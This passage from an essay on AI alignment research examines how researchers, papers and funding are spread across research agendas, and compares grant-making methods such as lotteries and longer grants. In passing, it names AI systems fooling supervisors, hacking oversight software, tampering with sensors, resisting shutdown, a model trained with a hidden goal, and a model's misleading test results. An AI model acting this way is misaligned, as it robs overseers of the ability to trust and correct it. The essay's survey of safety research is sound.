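| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| AI control (using models safely even if they try to misbehave) | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their goals) | 8 | 1% |
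| Everything else | 30 | 5% |

The middle of this table is unreliable because McAleese put each organization in a single category. He counted all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, although the company also works on other alignment problems. If he had counted them under language model safety instead, the two categories would have swapped totals. Commenters also thought he had undercounted the companies. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's 30, and McAleese agreed that his figures might be too low.

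The shares depend even more on who counts as an alignment researcher. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey of the field, estimates that over 500 people do "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs. Most of them work on the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. Adding 500 people to McAleese's 604 would make iterative alignment about 45% of the field. Someone who considers this work ordinary product development would leave them out and see a much more varied field.

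### Counting papers

The Shallow Review also sorts a year's publications by research agenda, its term for a line of work with similar methods or aims. According to its *Methodology* page, the compilers gathered about 3,300 links from preprints, forums and other lists for the year to November 2025. A language model helped filter them, and people made the final choices. The compilers then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. The table totals the entries under each of the review's main headings, excluding separate lists of company publications. Some papers appear under more than one agenda.

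| Type of work | Agendas | Entries | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying and shaping models' behaviour from outside | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Safety with many AI systems or many people's values | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to oversee or explain AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 3 | 13 | 2% |

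Four of the 74 agendas account for 22% of the entries. The largest has 57 entries and covers attacks on current models. The second largest has 44 and covers the family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders. Other teams kept working on sparse autoencoders even after poor results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to lose confidence in them.

These totals favour work that quickly becomes a paper. The compilers try to include early ideas, but say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". The totals count a team many times if it publishes a new attack every month, and omit a theorist who thinks for two years before writing anything.

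The compilers also guessed which core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded, using a list that the researcher known as davidad drew up in 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the results, some of which are below.

| Core problem | Agendas that address it |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
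| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| An AI system has reasons to resist being corrected or shut down | 6 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe system first | 3 |
| Plans good enough to solve alignment may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

The review estimates that one agenda can occupy 200 people and another fewer than five, so the gap between 24 and 6 doesn't mean that four times as many people work on specifying values as on resistance to shutdown. The zero also depends partly on labelling, since someone else could have listed scalable oversight under plans too complex to check. The list also reflects one view of the problem. A researcher who doubts that alignment will need a plan too complex to check has no reason to worry that nobody is working on it.

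### Is the field getting narrower?

Conference papers give some idea of the trend. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 34) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). Interpretability fell from 55.9% of the safety papers to 32.5%, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

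Agent foundations stayed about the same size, going from six of 34 papers (17.6%) to about eight of 1,290 (0.6%). Its share fell because the rest of the field grew. Interpretability grew from 19 papers to roughly 420 but also lost share, because other topics grew faster. On this measure, the field has become less dependent on its largest topic. However, the 2020 figures rest on only 34 papers, and many theorists publish on forums instead of at conferences.

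Silva and Oduro are more worried about what the field leaves out. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject. They argue that researchers who define safety as preventing catastrophes have decided in advance whose harm counts. Their method partly explains this result, because they assigned each paper to only one class and counted research on discrimination as ethics. But a safety paper could still have discussed how a failure affects different groups, and hardly any did. A funder who asks only which *safety* topics are neglected will miss this gap.

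An older count shows how quickly a gap can close. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 into the single category that best fitted each. Better ways of using human feedback made up 39% of the papers and interpretability 24%. None were classed as multi-agent safety or AI control.

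Published papers are a biased sample of the research companies do. Interpretability is fairly harmless to publish, Delaney and colleagues point out, but a company may keep quiet about its defences so that attackers can't study them. Delaney and colleagues therefore also asked what would motivate a company to work on each area, considering its reputation, regulation and whether the research makes products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so companies would have paid for it anyway.

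They named three areas that companies had little incentive to take up: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. This was too pessimistic about model organisms, since Anthropic soon trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. AI control wasn't on their list, and by 2025 people at all three companies were working on it; the Shallow Review has 22 entries for that year. A funder who read the zero in 2024 as a lasting gap would have been wrong within about a year.

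### When a small area is neglected

An area can be small for good reasons. It may need only a few people, or progress may depend on better models. Researchers may have tried the obvious ideas without success. People outside alignment may already be doing much of the work. Google DeepMind, for example, had published papers on how AI systems interact, but Delaney and colleagues left them out because they weren't specifically about safety.

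Funders need to judge the marginal value of another grant, and the proposals they rejected give them private evidence about it. If the best multi-agent safety proposal a funder rejected looks better than the worst interpretability proposal it accepted, it should move money from interpretability to multi-agent safety. If every rejected multi-agent proposal was poor, the area may need people more than money. Public counts of papers or staff can't distinguish between these two situations.

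### Lists and calls for proposals

Many newcomers learn which problems are worth working on from lists that large organisations publish. In January 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers recommended technical directions to people outside the company. These included interpretability, oversight, resistance to jailbreaks and making models forget dangerous knowledge. A month later, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Several of its areas, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, were also on Anthropic's list.

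$40 million is a lot of money for a field this size. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, it would pay for 200 researchers for a year, about a third of McAleese's 604.

A shared list of problems doesn't have to narrow the field. Open Philanthropy's research areas included conceptual work and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The UK government's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million and sought people from other disciplines, including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science.

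Nobody has measured how much these lists change what people work on. In Myers's research on the NIH, calls for proposals mostly attracted scientists who already worked on something very similar. If the same is true in alignment, naming a neglected area won't bring many people into it unless some researchers already work on similar problems. Funders could also publish up-to-date figures on how many applications each area has received, so that applicants could avoid the crowded ones.

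Funding is concentrated too, though the best public estimate is getting old. In late 2024, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which gives mainly on the advice of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Shallow Review lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of at least 24 of the 74 agendas, spread across most types of work, but doesn't total the amounts. Companies and governments also fund much research, so Good Ventures' share of all spending is smaller than its share of philanthropy.

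A single large funder can balance its grants across research areas, which is hard for ten small ones that don't talk to each other. But if its staff misjudge an area, researchers there have few other sources of funding. Ten funders would offer little more protection if they all relied on the same advisers.

### Looking under the streetlight

John Wentworth, who mentored the three trainees, thinks the field's choices are much worse than these counts suggest. In his December 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares safety researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most of them work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not humanity must solve those problems to survive.

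His main explanation is about who stays in the field. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model represents internally, even when its outputs are misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets a few small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

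This process can have a very large effect. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 10% of those on the hard problem and 70% of those on the easy one get results they can show, and everyone else leaves. After two years, one person is still working on the hard problem and 49 on the easy one. The value of each problem has no effect on this outcome.

So the popularity of a direction is poor evidence that it matters. But the argument doesn't show that popular work is useless, and Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He argues in other essays that they aren't.

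Wentworth adds two more explanations. The first is that the head of an AI company who wants to build powerful systems quickly will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety allows it. The second is that individual researchers avoid problems that seem too hard. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She sees no way to begin, so she turns to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards. This second explanation is hard to test, because Wentworth can treat any reason she gives, even a good one, as a rationalisation.

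Several people replied that researchers *should* prefer problems they can make progress on. A later reviewer of the post wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is just sensible attention to tractability. Another critic pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so someone who insists on tackling the central difficulty first may spend years on the wrong problem. The critic thought this kind of stubbornness had set alignment back as much as streetlighting had.

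Leo Gao, an AI researcher, compared Wentworth to the language and vision experts who used to say that neural networks only imitated understanding. Those experts thought that making networks bigger avoided the real problem, yet it brought enormous progress. Gao also recalled that researchers paid little attention to some of the most important papers when they came out. Gao's example counts against Wentworth's confidence that he can tell which work is superficial, but it also supports Wentworth's point that a field can reward the wrong work for years.

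In reply, Wentworth conceded that interpretability has a healthier culture than most alignment research, and that it might plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Part of the dispute is therefore about time. If little time is left, theorists may not finish, and companies are unlikely to adopt a completely new kind of AI system. Empirical researchers can at least give companies something to use on the systems they have. For example, Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools to find that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results were misleading, and those tools existed because people had worked on tractable problems.

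The counts fit parts of both accounts. McAleese's table includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre for agent foundations. It had ten technical researchers until that work ended in 2024, more than the eight who remain at other groups. Its leaders had become very pessimistic about solving alignment in time, so they resemble Alice, who understood the problem and gave up. Wentworth's critics can reply that people should leave a direction after years without much progress.

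Silva and Oduro also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, as one would expect if researchers choose problems they can measure. But most machine-learning papers on other topics probably rely on them too.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD and letting them form a mostly separate community. He blames university clubs for sending the field ordinary undergraduates, but a commenter familiar with MATS says only about 20% of its recent fellows were undergraduates. Nobody has compared physicists with other recruits. The Alignment Project's grants to specialists from other disciplines may provide some evidence if its staff track what those people achieve.

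### Asking what the next dollar would do

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, tries to account for marginal value when it makes grants. In its S-process, several recommenders each estimate how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do. A program then calculates how to divide the money, and the recommenders can discuss the result and revise their estimates. The funders make the final decision.

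In this simplified example, two recommenders, Nadia and Tom, each have $200,000 to give. Project A is a well-known interpretability team, and Project B is a new multi-agent group that only Tom believes in. The table shows how much value each person sees in giving each successive $100,000 to a project.

| | 1st $100,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia on A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Nadia on B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
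| Tom on A | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Tom on B | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Nadia and Tom take turns giving $100,000 to the project where they think it would do the most good, given what each project has already received. Nadia starts with A. Tom gives to B, because he values its first $100,000 at 9 and A's second at 5. Nadia then gives A its second $100,000, and Tom gives B its second, so each project ends up with $200,000.

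A committee that averaged the scores for the first $100,000 would prefer A by 7.5 to 4.5. If it then gave all the money to A, it would spend the last $100,000 on something both people value at 1.

The committee could instead average the two people's whole curves, which would give A $300,000 and B $100,000. Taking turns is better than averaging for a project with one strong supporter. If Tom is right about everything, taking turns produces 27 units of value and averaging produces 24. If Nadia is right, taking turns produces 14 and averaging produces 18. Whether favouring enthusiasts helps therefore depends on their judgement, and here it produces slightly less value on average.

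Recommenders can also game the process. If Tom and Nadia both think A is excellent but Tom expects Nadia to pay for it, he can understate its value and save his money for B. The fund has used the S-process for years, so it is clearly workable. But nobody has compared its grants with those an ordinary committee would have made from the same applications, and the case for it is still mostly theoretical.

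### Letting one reviewer decide

Some funders let a single reviewer approve a project that the others don't like. In the Danish Villum Foundation's programme for unconventional research, each reviewer can pick one proposal to fund regardless of the other scores. People often call this a golden ticket.

Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of seeing the merit in a good but unusual proposal. A majority will see it only 6% of the time, but at least one will see it 67% of the time. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of being wrongly impressed by a bad proposal, a majority will approve it about 1% of the time, but at least one will want to fund it 41% of the time. Golden tickets, which let a single reviewer fund a proposal, would therefore support far more good projects but also far more bad ones, so it makes sense to give each reviewer only one.

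In Baig and colleagues' experiment, alignment researchers agreed with one another well above chance only when they felt strongly and had already discussed the proposals. A funder might therefore hand out golden tickets after the discussion and make using them optional. This suggestion is a guess based on a small experiment about agreement, and nobody has shown that projects chosen this way turn out better.

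### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, fund any that are clearly outstanding, and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots for its exploratory grants since the 2010s, and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy have also tried it.

The argument for awarding grants by lottery is that reviewers are bad at ranking good proposals. Near the NIH's cutoff, their scores predicted success little better than chance, so a funder would lose little by choosing among those proposals at random, and reviewers would spend much less time debating them.

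A lottery also stops a slight shared preference from deciding every grant. Suppose ten proposals are about equally good, eight of them use a popular approach, and the funder can afford three. If every reviewer slightly prefers the popular approach, all three grants will go to it. A lottery gives a 53% chance that at least one grant goes to the other approach. But a lottery can only choose from the proposals that arrive, so it wouldn't add variety if all ten applicants had copied their topic from the same published list.

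These schemes have tested whether lotteries are practical and whether scientists will accept them. When Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for that programme, but only 40% for other grants. None of this shows that lotteries lead to better research.

### Longer grants

The best evidence on funding bold work concerns longer and more forgiving grants. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds people instead of projects. It appoints biologists for five years, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first renewal. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project the scientist has described in advance.

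Azoulay and his colleagues compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who mostly relied on NIH grants. After adjusting for earlier records, they estimated that HHMI's support led scientists to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. The HHMI scientists also moved further from their old topics and produced 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any they had written before their appointment. An increase in both hits and flops is what one would expect if they took bigger risks.

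HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so it may have spotted promise that their records didn't show. It also gave them more money and prestige, and the study can't separate the effects of money, time and tolerance of failure. The scientists were already very successful. A new alignment researcher without a secure job may respond differently to a longer grant, as Myers and Tham's survey suggests.

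Longer grants would still weaken the process Wentworth describes. In the earlier example, where people had to show results every year, almost nobody would be left on the hard problem after three years. If funders instead waited three years and kept everyone who had produced at least one result, 27 people would remain on the hard problem and 97 on the easy one. But the funders would also have paid 73 people on the hard problem for three years of work that produced no results. Someone who expects very powerful AI within two years would not accept that, unless the hard problem has to be solved first.

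A funder could test whether longer grants improve alignment research. It could take 40 applicants whom reviewers can't confidently rank and randomly assign half to three-year grants and half to renewable one-year grants. Outside experts would then judge the work without knowing which grant each person had.
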